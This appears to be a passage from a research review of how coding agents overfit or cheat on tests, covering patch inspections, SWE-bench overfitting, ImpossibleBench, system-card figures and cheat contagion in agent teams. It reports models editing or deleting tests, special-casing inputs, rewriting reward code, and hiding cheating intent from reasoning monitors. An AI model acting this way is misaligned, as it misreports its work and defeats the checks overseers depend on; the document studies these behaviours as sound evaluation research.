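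These restrictions ruled out the most obvious hacks, such as editing or skipping a test, but a model could still special-case a test's inputs. Han and colleagues consider the safeguards sufficient to minimise test hacking, but they did not run TDFlow without them, so the low rate could also be due to the models or the tasks. An agent that is free to edit any file might cheat more often.

### What a sample of fifty can rule out

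If a share *p* of all patches are cheats, the chance that a random sample of 50 contains none is (1 − *p*)^50. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* for which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

So finding no cheats in 50 patches is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5.8%. The table shows how likely a clean sample would be at other rates:

| True share of cheating patches | Chance of finding none in 50 |
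|---|---|
| 0.875% (7 in 800) | 64% |
| 2% | 36% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 10% | 0.5% |

If Li and colleagues' agents had cheated at TDFlow's rate, the inspection would still have found no cheats about 64% of the time, so finding none is not evidence that these agents cheated less than TDFlow did. Li and colleagues would have had to read 299 patches and find no cheats to bring the upper bound on the cheating rate below 1%.

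But 50 patches are enough to show that visible cheating can't explain most of the gain from reproduction tests. If 5.8% of the patches were cheats and all of them had passed, the honest success rate on bugs would be 61.5% instead of 67.3%, and the gain would be 38 points instead of 44. If the readers had noticed only half the cheats, the true rate of cheating could be as high as 11.6%, but the gain would still be more than 30 points.

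This calculation assumes that Li and colleagues drew the sample at random. We can also infer little from it about any particular benchmark or model. If the 50 patches were split evenly across the task sets, about 12 came from each, and finding no cheating in 12 patches is compatible with a cheating rate of up to 22%.

### What a reader can and cannot see

In the calendar example from the first section, a reader would immediately notice the patch that changes the expected result in the test from 28 to 29. The special case `if year == 1900: return 28` is almost as easy to spot if the reader can compare it with the test.

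Other patches are harder to judge. Suppose an agent puts this above the old leap-year condition:

```python
if year % 100 == 0 and year < 2000:
    return 28
```

The patch passes the test for 1900 and gives the right answer for 2000, but it gets 2100 wrong. The agent may have misremembered the calendar rule, or it may have looked for a plausible condition that would pass the test. A reader who knows the rule can see that the patch is wrong but can't tell which of these happened. In an unfamiliar codebase with hundreds of thousands of lines, the reader may not notice the mistake.

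The agent's log can help, which is an advantage of the TDFlow inspection. If the agent wrote that it would return 28 for 1900 because the test expects it, that would be strong evidence of cheating. But the absence of such a remark doesn't rule out cheating, because agents don't write down every reason for a change.

A good-faith fix that is too narrow is not cheating, so it should pass this kind of inspection. In the Django case described earlier, the agent corrected the editable form but missed the read-only page, and a reader looking for cheats would see a sensible change. The no-centuries rule would also pass, although it breaks February 2000. The inspections therefore don't show how many patches were correct, and neither team measured how many overfitted the tests.

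### How reliable the readers are

Programmers often disagree about patches unless they have agreed on criteria beforehand. Shi, Wei and colleagues at Google (2025) tested this in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, using 52 AI-written patches for five bugs. Every patch passed the previously failing test for its bug. Three of the researchers each wrote their own requirements for a valid fix, then judged every patch. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was only 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

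The raters disagreed about the cause of the bug, about whether unnecessary changes were acceptable, and sometimes about what the code did. They then worked out a standard template with the cause of the bug, a checklist of requirements, and examples of good and bad fixes. Three new raters who used the resulting rubrics reached a kappa of 0.66. These raters judged whether a patch was valid, not whether it was a cheat, but cheating seems no easier to judge because it also involves intent.

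A model that labels patches needs checking too, and the evidence on how well models label them is mixed. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents short competition problems with test files that were easy to exploit, and GPT-5 judged the solutions. On the clearly specified problems, GPT-5 wrongly labeled one solution as cheating and, as far as the researchers know, missed no cheats. But there were only about a dozen real cases of cheating, and people mainly reviewed solutions that an automatic check had flagged.

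Results were much worse in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026). It tested models on 517 synthetic records of coding sessions, which three software engineers had checked. A little over half of the sessions contained cheating. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged sessions one at a time and 63% when it could compare several, on a measure that penalises both missed cheats and false accusations. Models had particular trouble with cheats that depend on the meaning of the code rather than its form, while people did well on both kinds.

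Reading the final answer to a short, clear problem is much easier for a model than looking for a subtle cheat in a long session. Patches to real projects are probably in between in difficulty, so the GPT-5 labels in Li and colleagues' revision are hard to interpret without an error rate.

By a rough estimate, one round of runs with reproduction tests, across all the models and task sets, would have produced more than 2,000 patches. If GPT-5 labelled that many and the agents cheated as often as TDFlow did, there would have been about 20 cheats to find. GPT-5 found none. Li and colleagues' agents may have cheated less, GPT-5 may have used a narrower definition of cheating than the TDFlow engineers, or it may have missed the cheats. The published results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

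Adding a second model doesn't solve this, because two models can make the same mistake. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, two model judges agreed on 93.6% of runs. People also labeled some of the hardest cases without seeing the models' verdicts. On 23 cases where the models agreed with each other, people agreed with them only 18 times. The models' error rate is presumably lower across all runs, which include easier cases.

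### What a stronger inspection would need

A better inspection would use a larger random sample, chosen before anyone reads a patch and covering every model and benchmark. It should include both failing and passing patches and report them separately. Gabor and colleagues found that some agents hard-coded answers to a few test cases and still failed others. A researcher who reads only passing patches can estimate how much cheating inflates the score, but will underestimate how often agents try to cheat.

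The readers should not know where each patch came from. Researchers could mix patches from agents that had the tests, patches from agents that had only the issue, and the developers' fixes. Programmers sometimes write special cases for good reasons, so readers will probably flag a few patches by mistake. If they flag 2% of the developers' fixes and 2% of the patches from agents with tests, there is little sign that the tests led to cheating.

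At least two people should read each patch independently, using a written rubric that defines cheating and gives examples. For each bug, the rubric should also include the cause and any names or messages that a correct fix has to copy from the test. The researchers should publish how often the readers agreed before they discussed their answers.

Researchers can plant cheats to measure how many the readers miss. *HackBench*, a test set described in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), does this with records of AI agents doing machine-learning research. There were too few natural cheats of different kinds, partly because agents seldom cheated when told not to, so the researchers inserted synthetic cheats into 128 records and added 41 records with natural ones. The median record contains 264 commands, one of which is a cheat.

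The same approach would work for bug repair. Researchers could write 50 patches that special-case their tests, some crudely and some with plausible-looking conditions, and mix them in with the agents' patches. If readers found 40 of the 50, they would be catching about 80% of such cheats. Finding no cheats in 50 of the agents' patches would then be compatible with a cheating rate of up to about 7.3%, rather than the 5.8% that would apply if readers caught every cheat. The planted cheats would have to resemble real ones, though, or the estimate would be too optimistic. Researchers could also use the planted patches to test a labelling model before it labels thousands of patches.

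Finally, the researchers should both read each patch carefully and run it on tests the agent has never seen, because the two methods catch different problems. A test for February 2100 exposes both the special case for 1900 and the `year < 2000` condition, even if every reader missed them. It can't show whether the agent meant to cheat, and it can miss faults it doesn't cover. In Gabor and colleagues' experiment, no hard-coded solution to a clearly specified problem passed all the held-back tests, but a few solutions that relied on shortcuts did, and a few honest attempts failed one.

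## Patches that pass the visible test and fail the hidden ones

Before language models could repair software, researchers were already measuring test overfitting by running patches on tests that had not been used to produce them.

### Overfitting before language models

Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), tested two repair programs, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair. Both work by trial and error, deleting pieces of a program or copying in pieces from elsewhere in it until every test passes or the time runs out.

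The bugs came from 998 faulty versions of six small C programs that students wrote as homework. Each assignment had two independent sets of tests. The course instructor wrote one from the requirements, and the researchers produced the other mostly with KLEE, a tool that looks for inputs that exercise every branch of a program. In the main experiment, the repair programs used the instructor's tests to build their patches, and the researchers then ran the patches on the other set.

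Every patch passed all the tests used to build it, but the median patch from either repair program passed only 75% of the other tests. Patches overfitted less when the repair programs had more of the instructor's tests. If a student's program already passed most of its tests, an attempted repair was at least as likely to break something as to fix it.

One assignment was a function that returns the median of three numbers. A student's version failed when the third number was the median and the first was the largest. GenProg, working this time from the KLEE tests, changed the function to return the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first. Only one of the six tests had a second number smaller than the first, and in that test the third number was the median, so the patch passed them all. But the patched function returned 8 as the median of 6, 2 and 8, while the student's version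 had correctly returned 6.

GenProg overfits even though it can't intend to cheat, so overfitting evidently doesn't require intent. The students' own fixes overfitted too, and Smith and colleagues found no significant difference in overfitting between those fixes and the two repair programs' patches.

### Measuring the overfitting rate on SWE-bench

Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, studied the same problem with language models. The researchers are the IBM team that built e-Otter++. They used 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and for each one they took a finished patch from Agentless and a reproduction test from e-Otter++. Their overfitting rate is the share of patches passing the generated test that fail the hidden tests:

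overfitting rate = (patches that pass the generated test but fail the hidden tests) / (patches that pass the generated test)

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 of the 229 patches that passed the generated test failed the hidden tests (21.8%). With GPT-4o, the rate was 33.0%.

The patches that failed the generated test then went into a revision loop:

1. The loop runs the test on the old code and on the patched code. If the test fails on the old code and passes on the patched code, the loop stops.
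2. Otherwise, the model reads the error logs, the test, and the functions that the patch changed, and decides whether the code or the test is at fault.
3. The model rewrites whichever it blamed. The loop keeps the new version if it scores higher on a formula that rewards a test for failing on the old code, passing on the new code, and running more of the changed lines.

The loop repeats these steps up to 15 times. Revision raised the overfitting rate for both models:

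| Model | Stage | Passed the generated test | Of these, failed the hidden tests | Overfitting rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | before revision | 229 | 50 | 21.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | after revision | 251 | 64 | 25.5% |
| GPT-4o | before revision | 176 | 58 | 33.0% |
| GPT-4o | after revision | 198 | 71 | 35.9% |

The loop also achieved very little. Of the 220 Claude patches that entered it, 22 ended up passing the generated test, and 14 of those failed the hidden tests. One of the other eight had already been correct before the revision, and the loop broke two other correct patches, so the net gain was five tasks.

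A loop like this can break a correct patch when the generated test is wrong. e-Otter++ wrote a valid fail-to-pass test for about 63% of these tasks, so more than a third had no valid test to guide the revision.

The loop received only patches that had failed a test, and most of these were probably wrong to begin with. It broke only two correct patches, so at least 12 of the 14 failures out of 22 must have been wrong before revision. After revision, these patches passed a test, which makes their faults easier to miss.

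Claude changed only the code in 18 of its 22 revisions that ended in a pass. In the other four it changed the test, either alone or along with the code. In the loop, the model had to decide whether the code or the test was at fault, so changing the test was not circumvention.

### Hiding the test from the model

Hiding the test from a model should make it harder to tailor a patch to that test. Ahmed and colleagues therefore repeated the revision with the test hidden, telling the model only whether the test had passed. In a stricter version, they also withheld the extra hints, such as the line most likely to be faulty.

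| What the model received | Claude: failed the hidden tests | GPT-4o: failed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Test and hints | 14 of 22 | 13 of 22 |
| Hints only | 13 of 18 | 12 of 17 |
| Neither | 8 of 14 | 11 of 16 |

Fewer patches passed the generated test when the model wasn't shown it, but more than half of those that passed still failed the hidden tests. The samples are too small to rank the three versions. Withholding the generated test also reduced the number of patches that passed the hidden tests, from eight to five or six for Claude and from nine to five for GPT-4o.

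Selection is a more likely explanation for these failures than special-casing, because the model didn't know which inputs to special-case. If a model may try up to 15 times and stops at the first patch that passes, some wrong patches will pass by luck.

### A worked case: django-12308

The main example in the paper is another bug in how Django's admin site displays JSON. Read-only pages showed values in Python's notation, as `{'foo': 'bar'}`, instead of as valid JSON with double quotes. Gagaro (2020), in *JSONField are not properly displayed in admin when they are readonly*, reported the bug and suggested that the display function call the `prepare_value` method. Gagaro advised against calling Python's `json.dumps` directly, because that would not handle invalid JSON input.

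The patch from Agentless called `prepare_value`, as the report suggested, but it failed the generated test. The model then revised it to this:

```python
try:
    return json.dumps(value)
except (TypeError, ValueError):
    return empty_value_display
```

The generated test checks a single value, `{"foo": "bar"}`, and the revised patch passes it. The hidden test checks four values:

| Value in the field | What the hidden test expects | What the revised patch displays |
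|---|---|---|
| `{'a': {'b': 'c'}}` | `{"a": {"b": "c"}}` | `{"a": {"b": "c"}}` |
| `['a', 'b']` | `["a", "b"]` | `["a", "b"]` |
| `'a'` | `"a"` | `"a"` |
| `{('a', 'b'): 'c'}` | `{('a', 'b'): 'c'}` | the placeholder for an empty field |

The last value uses a pair of strings as a key, which JSON doesn't allow. `json.dumps` raises an error, and the patch then displays the field as if it were empty. The developers wanted the site to fall back on Python's notation. The old code showed values that way, so it would presumably have displayed this one correctly.

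Both the test and the patch are weak here. The test covers only one ordinary value. The patch calls `json.dumps` directly, against the advice in the bug report, and hides data from the person looking at the page. The hidden test is also a little strict, since the bug report mentions invalid input but doesn't specify how to display it.

Nothing in the patch suggests cheating. It correctly displays all three valid values in the hidden test, whereas a patch that special-cased the visible test would work for `{"foo": "bar"}` and little else.

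### Why the overfitting rate is not a rate of cheating

Ahmed and colleagues did not separate failures caused by weak tests from failures caused by weak patches, which they say would take extensive qualitative work that is hard to scale. Their rate therefore includes honest mistakes that the generated test failed to catch, along with any deliberate cheating.

Cheating is an unlikely explanation for most of the failures. Agentless wrote its patches without seeing the tests from e-Otter++, so the 50 failures before revision can't come from tailoring patches to those tests. They show how often a patch that passes a generated test is still wrong. Only the revised patches could be overfitted in the stricter sense used in the first section, which requires that the agent saw the tests.

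The tests and the patches were not fully independent, however. Ahmed and colleagues' paper on e-Otter++ explains that the generator chooses among its ten tests using candidate fixes from Agentless. A test that is consistent with an Agentless patch is therefore more likely to be chosen, even if both rest on the same misreading of the issue. This may have raised the overfitting rate somewhat.

The rate also depends on how many of the patches are wrong in the first place. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, provide figures that make this easy to see. They had current models write tests for 619 tasks and ran the tests on 82,579 patches that coding agents had produced, about a third of them correct. Tests from GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches, so they let through at most 11.4%, and they accepted 50.2% of the correct ones. Applying those two figures to different mixes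 of patches gives very different overfitting rates:

| Share of all patches that are correct | Overfitting rate with the same tests |
|---|---|
| 30% | 35% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 80% | 5% |

This calculation is rough because the figures are averages over tasks and Lu and colleagues left out tasks where every test generator in their panel reproduced the bug. But it shows that GPT-4o could have a higher overfitting rate than Claude 3.7 Sonnet just because more of its patches were wrong. It also helps explain why the rate was so high among revised patches.

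The tests in *SWEPatchTest* also reject many correct patches, a problem the overfitting rate doesn't capture. Tests from Claude Opus 5 accepted 66.8% of the correct patches, the highest share among the eight models in the main comparison. An agent that must satisfy such a test may have to abandon a good fix. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a test for Caddy, a web server, that requires an error when a certain setting is empty. Neither the issue nor the official tests include this requirement. The same test doesn't check the order of network addresses, but the official tests do.

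Ahmed and colleagues found one possible sign of overfitting that can be checked without hidden tests, which is that the generated test skips some of the lines the patch changed. A test can't reveal a fault in a line it never runs. The generated test ran a median of 100% of the changed lines for patches that also passed the hidden tests, and less than 80% for overfitted patches. The averages were much closer, at 95% and 90%, so low coverage is at best a reason to look at a patch again.

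### Newer models

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o are old models by now. The closest recent measurement comes from Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, who used 112 security-related bugs from projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust. Each bug comes with a reproduction input, which is a file or short program that triggers it. They checked whether each patch stopped the input from triggering the bug, and then ran the tests that the developers had added with their own fix. The models did not see the reproduction input:

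| Model | Stopped the reproduction input | Passed the developers' tests | Share of patches stopping the input that failed the developers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

The last column is close to an overfitting rate. It is lowest for the newest of the three models, but about a third of that model's patches that stop the reproduction input from triggering the bug still fail the developers' tests.

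These rates are not comparable with the 21.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because a reproduction input usually doesn't include the correct result. A patch can therefore pass just by preventing the failure. Le and colleagues give an example from the programming language PHP, where the call `range(9.9, [])` caused a crash. One possible patch reports an error unless both arguments are strings. This prevents the crash but also blocks `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is supposed to accept. As on SWE-bench, some of the developers' tests may also be too narrow and reject good patches.

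Le and colleagues also tested what happens when the model can see the reproduction input. This is more direct evidence of overfitting, because everything else stayed the same. On the 62 Go bugs, the input is a readable program that calls the faulty code:

| Claude Sonnet 4.0 on 62 Go bugs | Input hidden | Input shown |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped the reproduction input | 69.4% | 95.2% |
| Passed the developers' tests | 41.9% | 48.4% |

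Seeing the program raised the first score by about 26 points and the second by 6.5. Among patches that stopped the input from triggering the bug, the share that failed the developers' tests rose from about 40% to 49%. The model fixed more bugs properly, but most of the improvement in the first score didn't carry over to the developers' stronger tests. Each condition was run only once, so the 6.5-point gain (four bugs) could be partly chance. On the 25 C and C++ bugs, where the input was mostly an unreadable binary file, showing it to the model changed neither score.

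Li and colleagues measured their 44-point gain with tests their agents had already seen, as in the first row of this table. An independent set of tests might have shown a smaller gain. The difference would probably be smaller than in the table, because the developers' tests specify the correct result and often cover several cases.

A similar gap appears when agents write whole programs. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 specifications for software ranging from a small parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests covered one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combined features that the specification already required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test might check both in one query.

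Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden tests, but even the strongest scored lower on them than on the visible ones. The gap tended to be larger for bigger programs. Zhao and colleagues call it the "reward hacking gap". That name is misleading about intent, because an agent that builds each feature in good faith but fails to make them work together gets the same score as one that games the tests.

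### When the revision loop had the developers' tests

Ahmed and colleagues also ran their revision loop with the developers' fail-to-pass tests in place of the generated ones. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 223 patches passed these tests, but 13 of them (5.8%) failed regression tests. With GPT-4o, 194 patches passed and 22 of them (11.3%) failed regression tests.

These rates are much lower than the 25.5% and 35.9% from the generated tests, but the drop doesn't show that better tests made the patches more general. The fail-to-pass tests were no longer hidden, so a patch could count as overfitted only if it failed a regression test.

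More surprisingly, the developers' tests hardly raised the number of solved tasks. The paper reports a rise from 229 to 243 with Claude, or about three percentage points. These totals don't fit the other figures, since only 223 patches passed the fail-to-pass tests, which a patch must pass to solve a task. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. But it also reports that revision succeeded in just 25 cases with Claude, so the gain was at most 25 tasks, or 5.6 points.

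That is far below the 44 points in Li and colleagues' experiment, although both experiments gave a model the developers' tests. Different models and tasks may explain some of the difference. Roughly half of the 449 tasks were still unsolved, so a lack of room for improvement doesn't explain it.

The main reason is probably that the models received the tests at different stages and could do different things with them. Li and colleagues' agents had the tests before they wrote anything, and could search the whole project and edit any file. Ahmed and colleagues' loop started from a finished patch, and the model could rewrite only the test or the functions the patch had already changed. If Agentless had misdiagnosed the bug or edited the wrong file, the test could show that the patch was wrong, but the model had little chance to start again somewhere else.

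The results for TDFlow support the same conclusion. TDFlow starts again from the original code in every round, and with the developers' tests it solved far more tasks than Agentless did.

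## Experiments in which models do cheat on tests

The inspections of patches from ordinary bug repair found little or no cheating. Models cheat far more often in some other experiments, most of which give them a test that no honest solution can pass.

### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests in existing coding tasks so that they contradict the written description. An agent that follows the description will fail them, so every pass counts as cheating and the ideal score is 0%.

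They altered the tests in two ways. In the calendar example, the developers' test expects 28 days for February 1900. A "one-off" change replaces that number with a wrong one:

```python
assert days_in_february(1900) == 27
```

A "conflicting" change keeps the correct check and adds a wrong one:

```python
assert days_in_february(1900) == 28
assert days_in_february(1900) == 27
```

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes to the tests. For tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Zhong and colleagues ran each altered test on the old code and on the developers' fix, and kept it only if both failed it. They would have thrown out a test that expects 29 days, for instance, because the buggy function already returns 29. This left 349 tasks, each in both versions. A second set has 103 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Zhong and colleagues could not check these the same way because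 they had no reference solutions for them.

On the SWE-bench tasks, the agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback on what had failed. They were instructed not to change the tests. If they found that a test was wrong, they were supposed to stop and explain the problem instead of fitting the code to the test.

The check on the altered tests is imperfect because a test can reject the developers' fix without contradicting the issue. In the year 0 bug, for example, the developers' error message contains "no year zero". If the altered test expects "invalid year", both the old code and the developers' fix fail it. But the issue doesn't specify any wording, so an agent that copies the test's wording isn't cheating. Some passes on the one-off tasks may be legitimate for this reason.

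The conflicting tasks should have less of this problem, though they may not be free of it. In one of the paper's examples, from the astronomy library Astropy, an error message named the wrong attribute. The altered test requires the message to match the right name and then, for the same call, the wrong one. A message that mentions both names would pass, which seems more like a clumsy fix than a cheat.

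### How often the models cheated

These are the rates on the one-off SWE-bench tasks:

| Model | Share of tasks passed by cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% |

On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. The average over all the models tested was 38%. Even if a fair number of these passes did not involve cheating, the rates would still be far above the roughly 1% that Han and colleagues found in TDFlow.

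More capable models generally cheated more, although the two newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The models had no tools for these tasks and could only submit code, so they couldn't edit the tests. Zhong and colleagues also found that agents with more tools tended to cheat more, perhaps because developers train models mostly in settings with tools.

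Claude Opus 4 sorted the cheats into four types. Some agents edited the tests, some wrote special cases for the test inputs, some changed how the program compares values, and some made it give different answers to the same call. On the conflicting tasks, more than 79% of the cheats by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder were edits to the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four types.

Agents that pass these tasks have usually broken their instructions, but they may not have done so knowingly. In one Django task, the issue is a request to stop using outdated names for two database settings, but the altered test requires an outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that satisfied the test and justified it as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

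An agent also has some reason to trust a test over an issue. SWE-bench's own tests often contain requirements that the issue leaves out, so a model that has learned to follow the tests would do well on the benchmark. The instructions in this experiment ruled that out, but the habit might explain some of the cheating.

Models were poor at spotting these cheats. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 42% to 50% of the cheating runs on the SWE-bench tasks, and Claude Opus 4 flagged 57% to 65%. Both models are older than today's, but these results are another reason to be cautious about inspections that rely on a model's labels.

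The two monitors also flagged some successful runs on the original, solvable tasks, where the agents could see and edit the tests. Zhong and colleagues read some of these runs and found that most involved real cheating, including editing tests and special-casing. So models sometimes cheat even when an honest solution exists, in conditions fairly close to those of Li and colleagues' experiment.

### What raised and lowered the rate

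Zhong and colleagues compared four sets of instructions on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. The loosest set told the model to follow the description, pass all the tests, and leave the tests unmodified. The next loosest left out the requirement to pass the tests. GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time with either set. The strictest set told the model to stop and explain if the tests were flawed, and not to fit the code to them. With that set, GPT-5 cheated on 1% of tasks and o3 on 33%.

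The models cheated much less once the instructions stated what to do about a bad test. Removing the demand to pass every test was evidently not enough. The wording made no significant difference to scores on the original tasks, so the stricter instructions had no obvious drawback.

Instructions mattered less on the SWE-bench tasks. Looser instructions raised GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from 54% to 66%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

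The option to give up had a larger effect there. In the main experiment, the instructions told agents to stop if they found a flawed test, but the system kept the run going and reported each failed submission. When agents could end the run by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

Zhong and colleagues also varied access to the tests. Making the tests read-only left performance on the original tasks about the same and stopped agents from cheating by editing the tests. This helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly that way. Agents could still write code that special-cased the test inputs. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but agents then solved fewer of the original tasks.

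When agents could submit several times instead of once, their average cheating rate on the conflicting tasks rose from 33% to 38%, and their success rate on the original tasks rose from 80% to 83%.

Agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of difficult ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this is because an agent has to understand the code even to cheat. Another possible reason is that an agent that has fixed an easy bug has only one check left to fake, while an agent that can't fix the bug would have to fake much more.

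### Contest problems with fair and unfair tests

Most of the 154 contest problems that Gabor and colleagues used had fair tests. In nine of them, however, the tests contradicted the description or accepted only one of several valid answers. Some of the expected answers were arbitrary, so an honest solution had almost no chance of passing. The table gives the share of problems on which each agent hard-coded answers or tampered with the tests:

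| Agent | 145 clear problems | 9 problems with unfair tests |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.1% | 33.3% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.7% | 22.2% |

The last column represents only four, three and two problems, but the difference from the clear problems is large for every agent.

Many of the clear problems, shown in the middle column, were too hard for the agents. Claude Code solved only 42.1% of them honestly, yet it hard-coded answers on just three. The agents did not usually cheat outright on difficult problems with fair tests, even though they could open the file of expected answers.

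This conclusion depends on the definition of cheating. On another 20.7% of the clear problems, Claude Code wrote what Gabor and colleagues call a heuristic solution. Such a program might solve small cases properly and return a fixed answer for all large ones. They classed this as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking, their term for clear cheating. Their reason was that it could also be a best effort at a problem the agent couldn't solve.

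Hidden test cases added little to what the model judges found. Six of Claude Code's solutions to clear problems passed the visible cases but failed a hidden one. Of these six, only one was hard-coded, three were heuristic, and two were honest attempts with a mistake.

The researchers also ran ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, with the same simple set of tools. They found no clear trend over time across the ten models, but Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less with each generation. They caution that the problems stayed the same while the models improved, so newer models may still cheat on harder tasks.

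### Cheating learned in training

Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens behavior that led to high scores. If the score comes from tests, a cheat that passes them gets the same score as a real fix.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied cheating on coding tasks in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. According to Vaid's summary in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), a second model could detect the cheating by reading the agent's written reasoning. The researchers then trained the agent with a penalty for reasoning that this monitor flagged. Under heavy training, the agent kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention in its reasoning.

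A clean log from a repair agent is therefore less reassuring if training has penalised the model for describing its cheats.

Cheating learned on one kind of task can also carry over to others. Zhong and colleagues cite Denison and colleagues (2024), who trained models on simple tasks that were easy to game. The models then cheated in more complex settings, and sometimes rewrote the code that calculated their reward.

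Developers try to filter tasks that reward cheating out of their training data, but Anthropic has warned that reducing reward hacking in training becomes harder as models advance.

### What developers report about recent models

A system card is a report on a model's abilities and risks that developers publish when they release a major model. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports how often the model cheated on impossible coding problems. It cheated on 37.5% of them with no special instructions and on 20.0% when told not to. According to the summary, these rates were lower than those of all previous models, but 20.0% is still high for a model told not to cheat.

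The same summary lists deleting failing tests instead of fixing them as "overeager" behaviour, along with making sweeping changes to fix a local problem.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives figures from more ordinary work. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each continue 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff in a simulation. A monitor flagged minor misbehaviour in 13.62% of Astra's tasks and 19.46% of Sol's, and reward hacking was among the categories that were less common with Astra. These totals cover many kinds of misbehaviour, such as overstated confidence, so they are not rates of cheating on tests.

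OpenAI also gave the two models very hard hacking challenges and planted an easier, forbidden way to get the answer. Sol seriously attempted the forbidden route in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra solved only 1.3% of the challenges legitimately, so it mostly failed rather than cheat.

That is encouraging, but Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the challenge was impossible on purpose. OpenAI itself warns that good behaviour in an evaluation may not reflect true alignment if the model was reasoning about how it would be judged. Experiments with impossible tasks may therefore become less informative as models learn to recognise them.

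Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it has finished a task. Both behaviors are relevant to cheating on tests, but neither is a direct measure of it.

### Agents that see a teammate's cheat

In all these experiments, each agent worked alone. Vaid ran 17 experiments, mostly with GPT-5.6 Luna, to test what happens when agents can see one another's work. The problems came from the LiveCodeBench part of ImpossibleBench, and each had one wrong expected value. The instructions forbade agents from changing, bypassing or special-casing the tests, and said they could abort and explain if the task was impossible. Under these instructions, 7% of agents working alone cheated.

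Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code each member submitted in the previous round. The record labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated.

The cause was one sentence in the team instructions, stating that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to lone agents, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. Both groups had the same ban on cheating.

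Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of agents whose record contained only honest work. In a later experiment, Vaid planted the cheats, which shows more clearly that seeing one was the cause:

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | Cheated with one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

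Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

An accepted cheat could influence an agent by suggesting that cheating is allowed or by showing how to do it. Vaid's results support both explanations. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, so the label mattered, but most agents still copied the cheat. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who then saw one still cheated. Lone agents also cheated more often after seeing a working cheat with no author or label, in 12 of 60 cases instead of 4.

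Warnings from honest teammates worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. When the record had no labels, a warning in the team chat reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 to 18 out of 84, but 82% of agents still cheated after a warning when the record showed that the system had accepted the cheat.

The effect was strong but did not always last. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Vaid then planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where no code was labelled. Cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

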